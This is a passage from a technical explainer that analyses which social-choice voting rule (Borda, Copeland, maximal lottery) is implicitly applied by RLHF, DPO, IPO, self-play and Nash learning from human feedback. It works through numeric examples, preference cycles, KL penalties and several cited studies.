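A version of the linear condition holds for any reward model with smooth parameters. Wherever training reaches a flat point of the unpenalised loss, each parameter w satisfies

sum over y of (∂r(y)/∂w) · (predicted wins of y − actual wins of y) = 0

The sum runs over every response to every prompt, and ∂r(y)/∂w is the rate at which y's reward changes with w. If adjusting some combination of parameters can change one response's reward without changing the others, that response's win totals must match. A network that could do this for every response would follow Borda exactly on its training data.

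Otherwise, the order depends on the size of the errors. When developers compare every pair of responses to a prompt equally often, a response with a higher reward always has more predicted wins, counting half a win for a response against itself. Two responses therefore keep their Borda order if the gap between their actual win totals is larger than their two errors combined. In the running example, A leads B by 0.2 wins and C by a full win, so much smaller errors can reverse A and B than A and C.

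For a large reward model trained on real comparisons, Borda is an approximation, and nobody has bounded its error in practice. The impossibility theorems show that bad datasets exist, but not how common they are, and the measurements of reversed preferences come from a linear score on fixed features. Responses outside the training data have no recorded wins to match, so their rewards depend entirely on how the network generalises.

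## What RLHF, DPO and IPO push the model toward

Rewards only put the responses in order, while users see samples from the trained policy. For one prompt, the fully optimised RLHF policy, given earlier without a proof, is

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the training objective, the average reward minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), gives

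β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the only maximum is at π = π\*.

Under the ideal conditions of the Borda theorem, the Borda order therefore determines which responses gain most relative to the reference policy, not which response is most likely. A response y that starts out less likely than z, but has a higher reward, overtakes it only when

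β < (r(y) − r(z)) / log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y))

Suppose the reference policy produces A with probability 0.2, B with 0.7 and C with 0.1. When developers compare every pair equally often, the fitted rewards are 0.31 for A, 0 for B and −1.24 for C. The last column of the table instead uses rewards fitted to comparisons drawn from the reference policy.

| Response | Reference policy | Every pair equally often, β = 1 | Every pair equally often, β = 0.2 | Drawn from the reference policy, β = 0.2 |
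|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 27% | 57% | 9% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 43% | 90% |
| C | 10% | 3% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |

When every pair is compared equally often, A has the highest reward at every β, but it is the most likely response only when β is below about 0.24. In the last column, C makes up a tenth of the opponents, below the one-fifth threshold, so B's reward is higher than A's by about 0.20.

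As β falls, a response with a middling reward can gain probability at first and lose it later. At β = 2, B's probability rises slightly to 71%, because C loses more than A gains. As β falls further, B also loses probability to A.

The gap between gain and likelihood can be much larger for whole texts, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The log-probabilities of two answers can easily differ by 20. If the less likely answer has a reward 3 higher, it becomes the more likely one only when β is below 0.15. This is another reason to treat A, B and C as kinds of response, each covering many texts whose probabilities add up.

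### DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same optimum and solve it for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so the term with Z cancels. Putting the rest into the logistic loss gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

−log σ(β log(π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)))

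This is the reward-model loss with each response's reward replaced by β times the log of its gain. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function can be written this way for some policy, apart from a constant for each prompt that affects neither the predictions nor the optimum. So if the policy can give each response any probability, DPO searches the same rewards as an unrestricted reward model and ends at the same policy. The first two trained policies in the table are also DPO's optima for those values of β.

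DPO's original derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, but the change of variables does not need this assumption. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) notes that the optima of RLHF and DPO coincide more generally. DPO's implicit rule is therefore Borda, like RLHF's, because at the optimum each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins.

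Chen and colleagues prove that DPO's optimum is the same for every comparison distribution D only if preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If the optimum never changed, it would have to match the preference shares for any pair of responses, because developers could draw nearly all their samples from that pair. A single set of rewards would then have to match the shares for every pair, which is possible only under the Bradley–Terry model.

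The choice of reference policy can also count the annotators' preferences twice. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that generated the responses as the reference. When developers reuse a public dataset and don't have that model, they train a reference policy on the preferred responses. In the running example, with every pair compared equally often, A makes up 47% of the preferred responses, B 40% and C 13%. A reference policy that matched these shares would already favour responses in proportion to their wins, and DPO with β = 1 would then raise A's probability from 47% to 59%.

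With real networks, DPO and RLHF are only approximately equivalent, even on the same data, because a policy network generalises differently from a reward model with a separate score head.

### Responses missing from the data

Suppose the reference policy produces a fourth response, E, 10% of the time, but no annotator ever sees it. The DPO loss depends only on the ratios between the probabilities of A, B and C, so it is the same whether the trained policy never produces E or produces it 99% of the time.

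RLHF handles E differently because the reward model scores it, however unreliably, and the KL penalty applies to everything the policy produces. If E's reward equaled B's and the other three responses kept their relative shares in the reference policy, the optimal policy at β = 0.2 would produce E about 6% of the time.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the DPO and IPO losses keep the ratio between the probabilities of two compared responses near its reference value, but not the individual probabilities. Similarly, if the comparisons split into separate groups, such as A against B and C against E, the data determine the ratios within each group but not the balance between the groups. In a real network, that balance depends on where training starts and how changing the probabilities of the compared responses affects those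 of other responses.

Sparse labels can also cause the runaway rewards described earlier. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a few labels can be unanimous by chance even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one response, for example, three independent labels will all favour it about half the time. The fitted reward gap is then infinite, and because DPO has no separate reward to keep finite, the policy drops the losing response entirely, whatever β is.

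They suggest that RLHF is less affected by this in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. With majority labels in the running example, an L2 penalty on the rewards leaves A some probability, whereas fully optimised DPO gives B all the probability at every β.

### IPO: the Borda score as the reward

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO to keep the KL penalty effective when labels are one-sided. They begin with a family of objectives that maximise

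average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the sampling distribution D, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ(q) is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), and preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, the optimum is the same as for RLHF and DPO. This is not true in general. In the running example, everyone prefers A to C, so the average log-odds for A are infinite, while the Bradley–Terry fit puts A only 0.31 above B.

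IPO sets Ψ(q) = q. The first term is then the policy's average Borda score relative to D, so the reward is the Borda score. Because this score lies between 0 and 1, training can change the ratio between two responses' probabilities by a factor of at most exp(1/β).

Developers do not need to estimate the Borda scores before training. The IPO loss for one comparison is

(log(π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) − 1/(2β))²

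For every label, IPO sets the same target: the preferred response's log gain should exceed the other's by 1/(2β). When annotators disagree, the targets have opposite signs, and the average target for y over z is M(y, z)/(2β), where M is the majority margin. IPO is therefore a least-squares fit to majority margins, like the squared loss discussed earlier. If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from D, the best fit makes the gap between two responses' log gains equal to the difference in their Borda scores, divided by β.

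IPO ranks responses in the same order as DPO for the same D, but the same β changes the policy much less, because Bradley–Terry reward gaps are about four times the Borda gaps when opinion is nearly even. With every pair compared equally often, A's Borda score is only 0.067 above B's, while its Bradley–Terry reward is 0.31 above. Starting from the reference policy in the table, IPO with β = 0.2 produces A 28% of the time, about the same as DPO with β = 1. Under IPO, A overtakes B only when β is below about 0.053.

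Some descriptions of IPO differ on which opponents a response is scored against. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) defines the reward as the win rate against the reference policy, while Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define it as the win rate against whatever policy generated the data. The loss uses the pairs in the dataset, so the second definition describes what training optimises. In the running example, if the data contain every pair equally often, A scores higher under the second definition, where the opponents are then a uniform pool, and B scores higher under the first.

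A model that fits the IPO loss perfectly can still make the preferred response less likely than the rejected one. According to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), this happens for a recorded pair whenever the rejected response starts more than exp(1/(2β)) times as likely as the preferred one. Suppose β = 0.5, the only label prefers A to B, and B starts 3.5 times as likely as A. The loss reaches zero when A's probability has grown by a factor of e (about 2.7) relative to B's, which leaves B about 1.3 times as likely as A.

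### Win rates within a group of samples

A developer can also optimise win rates by reinforcement learning, without a fixed dataset. One way is to sample several responses from the current policy and reward each with its average win rate against the others. If the samples are independent, a response's expected reward is its Borda score relative to the current policy.

The composition of each group matters in the same way as the comparison distribution. For example, a group might contain eight samples, with a response scoring half a win when it is compared with another copy of itself.

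| Group | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 A, 4 B, 1 C | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| 2 A, 3 B, 3 C | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

Subtracting the group's average reward does not change this order, because the average win rate in any group is one half. Rewarding majority verdicts instead of shares puts B first in every group that contains it.

Unlike the reward from a fixed reward model, this reward changes as the policy changes. If the policy rarely produces C, A gets few of the wins over C that had put it ahead of B.

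Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, study the same change of opponents for IPO. Their online version keeps the squared loss but draws both responses from the current policy. They prove that training can stop only at a policy that satisfies

π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(Borda_π(y)/β)

where Borda_π is the Borda score against π itself. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each player tries to beat the other and pays a KL penalty. As β shrinks, it approaches a maximal lottery, so using the model's own samples changes IPO's implicit rule.

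With the reference policy (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and β = 0.05, offline IPO on uniformly chosen pairs produces A 52% of the time. The online optimum produces B 95% of the time.

Online DPO generally stops at a different policy from online IPO. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with only two responses, the two methods stop at the same policy only when opinion is evenly split. Otherwise, they favour the same response but by different amounts. If 60% prefer the first response, online IPO raises its log-probability relative to the other by 0.1/β, and online DPO raises it by 0.41/β.

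### Repeated rounds

Developers often train in rounds: they collect comparisons of the latest model's responses, train again, and sometimes replace the reference policy with a newer model. Chen and colleagues model this as a sequence of fully optimised IPO steps:

π_next(y) proportional to π_now(y)^α · π_ref(y)^(1−α) · exp(Borda_now(y)/β)

Here α sets how closely the reference policy follows the current model. With α = 0 the reference never changes, and with α = 1 each round uses the latest model as its reference. In Borda_now, a share s of the opponents comes from the current model and the rest from a fixed pool.

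The running example shows how much depends on s. Suppose the model starts with equal probabilities for A, B and C, the fixed pool is also uniform, β is 0.2 and α is 1.

| Rounds completed | A, fixed opponents (s = 0) | B, fixed opponents (s = 0) | A, current opponents (s = 1) | B, current opponents (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 38% | 52% | 38% |
| 2 | 65% | 33% | 51% | 47% |
| 3 | 73% | 27% | 41% | 59% |
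| 5 | 84% | 16% | 21% | 79% |
| 10 | 97% | 3% | 2% | 98% |

After one round, both procedures favour A. With fixed opponents, A keeps its advantage and eventually takes all the probability. With current opponents, the first round cuts C to 10%, so B has a higher Borda score than A from then on. With a mixture of the two, A wins in the long run if s is below 0.4, because the fixed pool permanently keeps C above one fifth of the opponents. B wins if s is above 0.4.

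A more general result agrees with the last two columns. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, studies groups of models that train on their own preference data while observing one another. In the special case of a single model whose reference and opponents both follow its current policy, a Condorcet winner attracts the policy once it is close enough. If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, no single response attracts the policy.

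Repeated training can also remove nearly all variety. If the policy settles with α below 1, the update gives

π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(Borda(y)/(β(1 − α)))

A partly moving reference therefore acts like a smaller KL weight, β(1 − α). Setting α to 0.9 has the same long-run effect as dividing β by ten. With fixed uniform opponents, a uniform fixed reference and β = 0.2, setting α to 0.9 raises A's final share from 52% to 97%.

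Chen and colleagues prove a version of this collapse for strongly transitive preferences in which each response does strictly better than the next against at least one opponent. With α = 1, the top response's probability approaches 1. With α below 1, every response keeps some probability, but the top response's share can come arbitrarily close to 1 when updates are aggressive or the reference closely follows the model. They also attribute the collapse to sampling from the current model, but the table shows the same collapse with fixed opponents, so such sampling isn't necessary. The opponents determine which response has the advantage, and a moving reference lets that advantage build up each round.

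The running example is not strongly transitive, so the theorem does not cover it. The example's collapse onto A or B follows directly from the update rule.

### Cycles and stability

When majorities form a cycle, the policy may never settle. Chen and colleagues analyse three responses where a share 1/2 + a of annotators prefers each response to the next one round the cycle. The reference policy and the fixed pool are uniform. Equal probabilities are then a resting point, but an unstable one if

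α² + a²s²/(3β²) > 1

A policy that starts slightly away from equal probabilities keeps circling instead of converging. As one response becomes common, the response that beats it gains an advantage and takes over, and is later replaced in the same way.

With α = 1, this happens at every β as long as some opponents come from the current model. With a fixed reference, two-thirds majorities and all opponents drawn from the current model, IPO becomes unstable when β is below about 0.096. DPO's threshold is four times as high, about 0.385, because its reward gaps near an even split are about four times as large. Taking half the opponents from the fixed pool halves both thresholds.

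For IPO, Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees convergence to a single policy from any starting point:

α + s‖M‖/(4β) < 1

where ‖M‖ is the largest singular value of the matrix of majority margins, a measure of its overall size. The running example, with α = 0 and only current opponents, meets this condition when β is above 0.26. Vojnović proves that with a fixed reference and current opponents, a β above 1/2 is enough whatever the preferences are. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the two-thirds cycle, the first guarantees convergence only above 0.144, and the policy is still locally stable between 0.096 and 0.144.

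These thresholds apply when each round fully re-optimises the model. Online IPO, as Calandriello and colleagues define it, takes gradient steps instead, and smaller steps can approach the same equilibrium without overshooting it.

Chen and colleagues ran the IPO update for 3,000 rounds on the preference matrices they built from HelpSteer. On the cyclic matrices, average oscillation increased as the reference followed the model more closely or as s/β rose, though the amount varied widely between matrices. On the strongly transitive matrices, the same changes reduced the final policy's variety to close to zero.

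These runs applied the formula to matrices of four responses and did not train a language model. Every round in them also reached its optimum, whereas a real pipeline may run only a few rounds and stop each one early. In the running example, the model would still produce A most often after two rounds, even with all the opponents drawn from the current model.

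## Training methods that aim at a Condorcet winner or a maximal lottery

Online IPO approaches a maximal lottery as the KL weight shrinks. Other methods aim at the lottery directly. They replace the reward model with a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the share of annotators who prefer the first. Developers still fit it by maximising the probability of the recorded choices. Because the network makes a separate prediction for each pair, a flexible enough one can reproduce any preference matrix, even a cyclic one. In the running example, the best fit matches all three shares exactly, which a Bradley–Terry fit cannot do.

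The next step is to find a policy that does well under those preferences. In 2023, Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which does this by treating training as a game between two policies.

### The game between two policies

Each player chooses a policy, and an annotator compares one response from each. Leaving out the KL penalty for now, the first player solves

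max over π, min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a random annotator prefers the response from π. The first player wants the policy with the best win rate against its most damaging opponent.

A win rate is one half plus half the majority margin, so

P(π ≻ π′) = 1/2 + 1/2 × sum over a and b of π(a) · M(a, b) · π′(b)

Maximising the worst-case win rate is therefore the same as maximising the worst-case expected margin. Both players have the same options and one's gain is the other's loss, so the value of the game is a win rate of one half. An optimal policy therefore has a non-negative expected margin against any opponent, which makes it a maximal lottery by definition.

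Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove this equivalence when a tie counts as half a win for each response. Annotators who are indifferent between two responses produce this even split on average if they pick at random. Some may instead favour whichever response they see first, so developers should randomise the order.

If there is a strict Condorcet winner w, the optimal policy always produces it. A policy that sometimes produces other responses loses on average to one that always produces w, because they tie when both produce w and w has a positive expected margin over every other response. In the running example, a policy that produces A 10% of the time and B 90% loses to "always B" by an expected margin of 0.02. A's unanimous win over C doesn't help, because a good opponent never produces C.

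Liu, Long and colleagues also prove the converse in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, every equilibrium randomises over at least three responses.

The comparison distribution D does not appear in the game, so developers can change how often they sample C without changing the equilibrium, as long as the preference model still predicts every pair correctly. Under Borda, by contrast, C's share of the samples determined whether A or B won.

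### One model playing against itself

Training two language models against each other takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues show that one model is enough, because two copies that start with the same policy would make the same updates. Both copies receive the same payoffs, since swapping the players only changes the sign of the margin.

Self-play preference optimisation (SPO) rewards each sampled response with the group win rate described earlier. The opponents change as the policy changes, so the long-run result need not be the Borda winner.

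The guarantee comes from the theory of regret, the amount by which a learner does worse over many rounds than the best fixed strategy would have done. A policy has zero margin against itself, so if a fixed rival had an average margin of g against the policies from T rounds, the learner's regret would be at least gT. Standard learning algorithms keep average regret close to zero over a long run, so g cannot be far above zero. The rival's average margin against these policies equals its margin against the average policy. No rival can therefore beat the average policy by much, which makes that policy close to a maximal lottery.

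This result is about the average policy. When majority preferences form a cycle, the latest policy may keep circling. Averaging a network's weights does not average its output probabilities. Developers who want the average policy would therefore have to keep earlier versions and choose one at random for each response, or train another model to imitate the mixture.

### A cycle with unequal margins

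The running example has a Condorcet winner, so it doesn't show how the lottery's probabilities are set. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a to b, 70% prefer b to c and 65% prefer c to a. Twenty annotators produce these shares if eight rank the responses b, c, a; six rank them a, b, c; five c, a, b; and one a, c, b.

| Response | over a | over b | over c | Average win rate | Majority wins | Maximal lottery |
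|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.475 | 1 | 4/9 |
| b | 0.40 | – | 0.70 | 0.550 | 1 | 3/9 |
| c | 0.65 | 0.30 | – | 0.475 | 1 | 2/9 |

Copeland ties all three responses, and Borda picks b. The maximal lottery produces a most often, although a ties for last under Borda.

At this equilibrium, each response must break even against the lottery. For a and b this requires

0.3 · p(c) − 0.2 · p(b) = 0

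0.2 · p(a) − 0.4 · p(c) = 0

which gives probabilities in the ratio 4 : 3 : 2. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The lottery favours a because b has the largest victory, over c, and only a beats b. If the lottery produced a less often, an opponent could profit by playing b.

Oddly, this means that a response can become less likely when an annotator ranks it higher. Suppose the annotator who ranks the responses a, c, b moves b above c. The share who prefer b to c rises to 75%, and the lottery becomes 50% a, 30% b and 20% c, so b's probability falls from 33% to 30%.

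The lottery's probabilities also don't match the shares of annotators who rank each response first. In the original electorate, 40% rank b first, 35% rank a first and 25% rank c first. Random dictatorship would reproduce those shares, but the maximal lottery sets its probabilities to balance the pairwise contests.

A Bradley–Terry fit to the same data, with every pair compared equally often, gives b a reward 0.20 higher than the other two. With a small KL weight, the policy produces b nearly every time, although 60% of annotators prefer a to b. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* argues that always choosing the Borda winner in a cycle does not reflect the lack of consensus.

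The outcome of the game still depends on the labels. If developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, every margin becomes 1 and the lottery gives each response a probability of one third. When there is a Condorcet winner, majority labels do not change the outcome, because the equilibrium then depends only on which response wins each contest.

### Consistency when voters or responses change

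*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) proves that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies both population consistency and composition consistency. Population consistency requires that if two separate groups of voters produce the same lottery, the combined group produces it too. Composition consistency applies to any set of similar candidates, meaning candidates that every voter ranks next to one another. The number of candidates in the set must not affect the set's total probability, and the rule must divide that probability among them as it would if they were the only candidates.

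Because of the second property, adding a duplicate does not change the lottery's probabilities for the other responses. If developers add a copy of a to the cycle and compare every pair equally often, the Borda winner changes from b to c, because c now beats two opponents. The maximal lottery still gives b a probability of 3/9 and c 2/9, and the two copies of a share 4/9.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also cite a 2020 theorem by Brandl and Brandt that avoids Arrow's impossibility by letting the outcome be a lottery. Under certain assumptions about how people compare lotteries, maximal lotteries are the only rule that treats voters equally, respects unanimous preferences and satisfies a version of Arrow's independence condition.

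### The three-colour experiments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared SPO with RLHF in a small experiment. They asked Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, to name its favourite colour. Red stood for response A in the running example, blue for B and green for C. For each dataset they generated 2,048 comparisons, each time drawing two colours and one simulated annotator at random.

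One copy of the model was trained as a Bradley–Terry reward model, and a second was trained on its rewards with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A third was trained with SPO, using win shares taken directly from the dataset instead of a learned preference model. Both the PPO and SPO policies were trained with a KL weight of zero.

| Simulated preferences | RLHF | SPO |
|---|---|---|
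| Running example | A, probability near 1 | B, probability near 1 |
| Only A and B, with 60% preferring B | B, probability near 1 | B, probability near 1 |
| Symmetric three-way cycle | C, probability 1 | about 33% each |

In the first two rows, C changes the RLHF winner from B to A, while the SPO winner stays B. In the cycle, all three colours have the same Borda score, so which one RLHF picks depends on noise.

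These results match the theory for both rules, but the cycle is a weak test of SPO. The researchers drew 10% of each SPO batch uniformly from the three colours and increased a bonus for varied output. Both measures push the policy toward equal probabilities, which are also the equilibrium here. A cycle with unequal margins, such as the one above, would separate the effect of these measures from convergence to the maximal lottery. The two methods also had different training lengths, batch sizes and learning rates, so the experiment cannot show which learns more efficiently.

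Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control tasks rather than on language models. When the combined preferences of several groups were cyclic, SPO found the minimax winner, while the reward-model approach always converged to a single behaviour.

### How likely are cycles?

The case for a lottery is stronger if cycles are common. For three responses, Liu and colleagues find by simulation that about 6% of all possible ways to divide annotators among the six rankings produce a cycle. They then prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses n grows. With at least three annotators,

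probability of a cycle ≥ 1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n)

for positive constants c₁ and c₂.

Their simplest version assumes that every ranking is equally likely, which social choice theorists call impartial culture. A more general version uses the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. An annotator builds a ranking from the top down, choosing each next response from those that remain, with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits as n grows, and annotators must rank independently.

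A Condorcet winner also becomes less likely as the number of responses, n, grows. With three annotators, the probability that one exists falls roughly as 1/√n, and the rate approaches 1/n as the number of annotators increases through odd values. The probability still tends to zero if fewer than half of the annotators have arbitrary preferences and the rest follow the Luce model.

These results describe a fixed panel of annotators, which may have majority cycles that the population does not. Under the Luce model, the probability that a random annotator prefers one response to another is its weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the logarithm of the weight as the reward. The population therefore has no majority cycle, however many responses there are. For example, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, the population prefers the first response to the second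 by 60% to 40%, and both to the third by larger margins. A panel of three annotators drawn at random from this population has a 1 in 30 chance of having a majority cycle.

So the theorem does not show that reward models cannot represent a large population's preferences. Under the Luce assumption with distinct weights, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to enough split labels would recover the population's ranking, and the preference model would yield the same winner. In the equal-ranking version, the population is evenly divided on every pair, so any cycle in a panel's preferences comes from sampling.

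Real preferences may also violate the assumption about weights. If the limits stay fixed, no response has a sizeable chance of being an annotator's first choice when there are many candidates. But on a factual question, nearly everyone may prefer a correct answer to thousands of wrong ones. Cycles could still form among equally good correct answers, but it would matter little which of them was chosen.

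Disagreement among annotators can also follow a pattern rather than being independent noise. Suppose annotators differ only in the answer length they prefer, and each likes an answer less the further it is from that length. With an odd number of annotators and no ties, majority preferences then cannot form a cycle. Other patterns produce cycles that persist however many people developers ask, as in the electorate of twenty above. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it can be unrealistic to assume all rankings are equally likely, and their theorem gives no estimate of how often real annotators' majority preferences form cycles.

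### Smith consistency

When there is no Condorcet winner, a weaker standard is membership in the Smith set, whose members each beat every response outside it. A rule is Smith consistent if it chooses only from this set.

Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, a maximal lottery produces only responses in the Smith set. Suppose a policy sometimes produces a response outside the set. An opponent could play the maximal lottery for the Smith set alone, which would at least break even against the policy's responses inside the set and win on average against those outside. The policy would then lose on average, so it could not be a maximal lottery.

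The lottery need not give every member of the Smith set positive probability, although it does when the set has three members. Liu and colleagues also give an example with four responses. The first three form a symmetric cycle, and the fourth beats the first but loses to the other two. The fourth belongs to the Smith set because it beats a member of the cycle, but the lottery never produces it.

The proof requires only that the preference model gets the direction of each majority right. Errors in the size of the margins can change the probabilities within the Smith set, but cannot give any probability to a response outside it. But a small error near 50% can reverse a majority. If the preference model estimated that 49% of annotators prefer B to A in the running example, A would become the Condorcet winner and receive all the probability.

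Maura-Rivero and colleagues use the Smith set to answer the objection that no single text could beat every other possible text. They suggest that the set for a request to summarise the French Revolution might contain many good summaries that majorities prefer to any text outside it. This argument works only if the set is small enough to exclude poor responses. Liu and colleagues note that when the majority winner of each pair is random, the probability that one cycle includes every response approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. The Smith set then contains every response, so Smith consistency does not exclude any of them.

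### What the KL penalty changes

The results so far assume no KL penalty, but practical versions of NLHF include one for each player:

P(π ≻ π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that this game has a unique equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy. This is also the policy at which online IPO can stop.

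According to Nan and colleagues, Munos's method improves the policy step by step against a blend of the current and reference policies. A closely related update, known as mirror descent, is

π_next(y) proportional to π(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π))

where η is the step size and P(y ≻ π) is y's win rate against the current policy. Each step pulls the policy slightly back toward the reference and increases the probability of responses that beat the current policy. With suitably chosen step sizes, the policy itself converges, so there is no need to average over rounds.

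The equilibrium it reaches depends heavily on β. The table shows this dependence for the unequal cycle, with a reference policy that gives each response a probability of one third.

| β | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 34% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 40% | 26% |
| 0.02 | 42% | 36% | 22% |
| approaching 0 | 44% | 33% | 22% |

When β is large, the policy stays close to the reference, so each response is compared with nearly the same alternatives as under Borda with D equal to the reference policy. The probability of the Borda winner, b, therefore rises most. The most likely response changes from b to a only when β falls below about 0.045.

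The penalty can also stop a Condorcet winner from being the most likely response. In the running example with equal reference probabilities, A is the most likely response when β is above about 0.43. If the reference policy instead produces A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%, B is more likely than A only when β is below about 0.079. At any positive β, every response that the reference policy can produce keeps some probability, so strict Condorcet and Smith consistency hold only in the limit as β approaches zero.

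The reference policy can also reflect a kind of vote. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compare a pretrained model to a random dictatorship in which people who wrote more of the training text have more influence. Keeping the policy close to a pretrained model gives weight to those writers as well as to the annotators.

A weaker guarantee survives the penalty. At equilibrium, no opponent can gain by changing its policy, which implies that

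P(π ≻ q) ≥ 1/2 − β · KL(q ‖ π_ref)

for every rival policy q. Suppose the rival samples only from one kind of response, which makes up a share s of the reference policy's output. Its KL divergence is then log(1/s). With β = 0.05 and s = 10%, the equilibrium policy wins at least 38% of comparisons. The bound is useful for common kinds of response, but not for a single long text whose reference probability is extremely small.

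Vojnović likewise finds that groups of models with fixed references reach only an approximate maximal lottery. When both the references and the opponents change with the models, the group's average policy over the rounds is a maximal lottery to within an error that he bounds.

### Properties that the penalty can improve

The regularised rule loses exact Condorcet consistency, but *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proves that regularisation improves the axiomatic properties of the von Neumann winner. The paper reports that Borda still fails key axioms when regularised, and it therefore recommends algorithms based on the von Neumann winner.

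*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) credits Korkmaz with proving that the KL-regularised equilibrium satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, population consistency, a regularised form of Pareto optimality and approximate strategy-proofness. It adds that these properties do not generally hold when the KL penalty is replaced with another strongly convex penalty.

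Approximate strategy-proofness means that an annotator can gain little by misreporting preferences. The smoothness of the regularised equilibrium partly explains why this is plausible. Suppose 501 of 1,000 annotators prefer B to A, and two of those 501 switch to A. A maximal lottery then goes from always choosing B to always choosing A. With β = 0.05 and equal reference probabilities, the regularised policy's probability of choosing B falls by only about one percentage point.

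Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that independence of irrelevant alternatives has several meanings. One version requires the ratio between two responses' probabilities to stay the same when a third response becomes available. The KL-regularised equilibrium does not satisfy this version. In the running example with equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, B is about 2.7 times as likely as A when they are the only responses, but about 2.1 times as likely when C is also available. Arrow's version for lotteries requires the collective comparison of two lotteries to depend only on preferences over the responses they contain.

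### Finding responses that the model rarely produces

A small β brings the equilibrium closer to a maximal lottery but can make the equilibrium harder to learn. Methods that compare only the current model's responses may never find a good response that the reference policy almost never produces.

Nan and colleagues prove this for INPO, a form of iterative Nash learning that trains directly on pairs with a squared loss. In a case they construct, the policy stays a fixed distance from equilibrium, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as the number of samples is at most

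(δ/4) · exp(1/(4β))

At 95% probability, this covers about 3,400 samples for β = 0.02 and about 900 million for β = 0.01. At β = 0.1 the bound is less than one sample, so it is uninformative. The bound describes the worst case, and typical prompts may need far fewer samples.

Their solution trains an additional policy to look for opponents that expose poorly explored parts of the game. When they used a practical version to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model with eight billion parameters, it outperformed the RLHF and NLHF baselines they tested. Better benchmark scores do not show whether the trained policy is closer to a maximal lottery, because exploration can also help a method find responses that every voting rule would favour.

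These experiments show that Nash learning and self-play can train small open language models, but not that any laboratory uses these methods for a deployed model. Google DeepMind introduced NLHF, and Google researchers contributed to SPO and the three-colour experiments, but research publications alone do not show how the company trains its products.

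## How to test which rule a training run applies

Developers who know enough about a training run can derive its voting rule without an experiment. Otherwise, they can train a model on preferences from artificial annotators, chosen so that different rules would favor different responses, and see which response gains most.

### Deriving the rule from the pipeline

Deriving the rule that a training run applies requires five facts: how the labels record disagreement, which pairs annotators compare and how often, which loss the fit minimises, how freely the model can score each response, and how the policy uses the scores. The table gives the prediction for some common combinations. In every row except the last, the model can score each response freely.

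| Labels and comparisons | Training | Predicted rule |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments kept, both responses drawn from D | Logistic or squared loss | Borda relative to D |
| Majority of the population, every pair equally often | Logistic or squared loss | Copeland |
| Majority of a small panel, averaged over many panels | Logistic or squared loss | Between Borda and Copeland |
| One label per pair, each prompt fitted separately | Logistic loss | Copeland on the labels drawn |
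| One annotator's ranking per prompt, each prompt fitted separately | Logistic loss | Random dictatorship |
| All judgments kept, arbitrary counts per pair | Logistic loss | No fixed rule, so solve the fit |
| All judgments kept, every pair equally often | Loss that counts misordered pairs | Kemeny |
| All judgments kept | Preference model and self-play, small β | Maximal lottery |
| Any | Reward with few shared features | Possibly none of these |

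The RLHF run in the three-colour experiment fits the first row, with a uniform D, so the predicted winner is A. The run did produce A.

### Changing how often C appears

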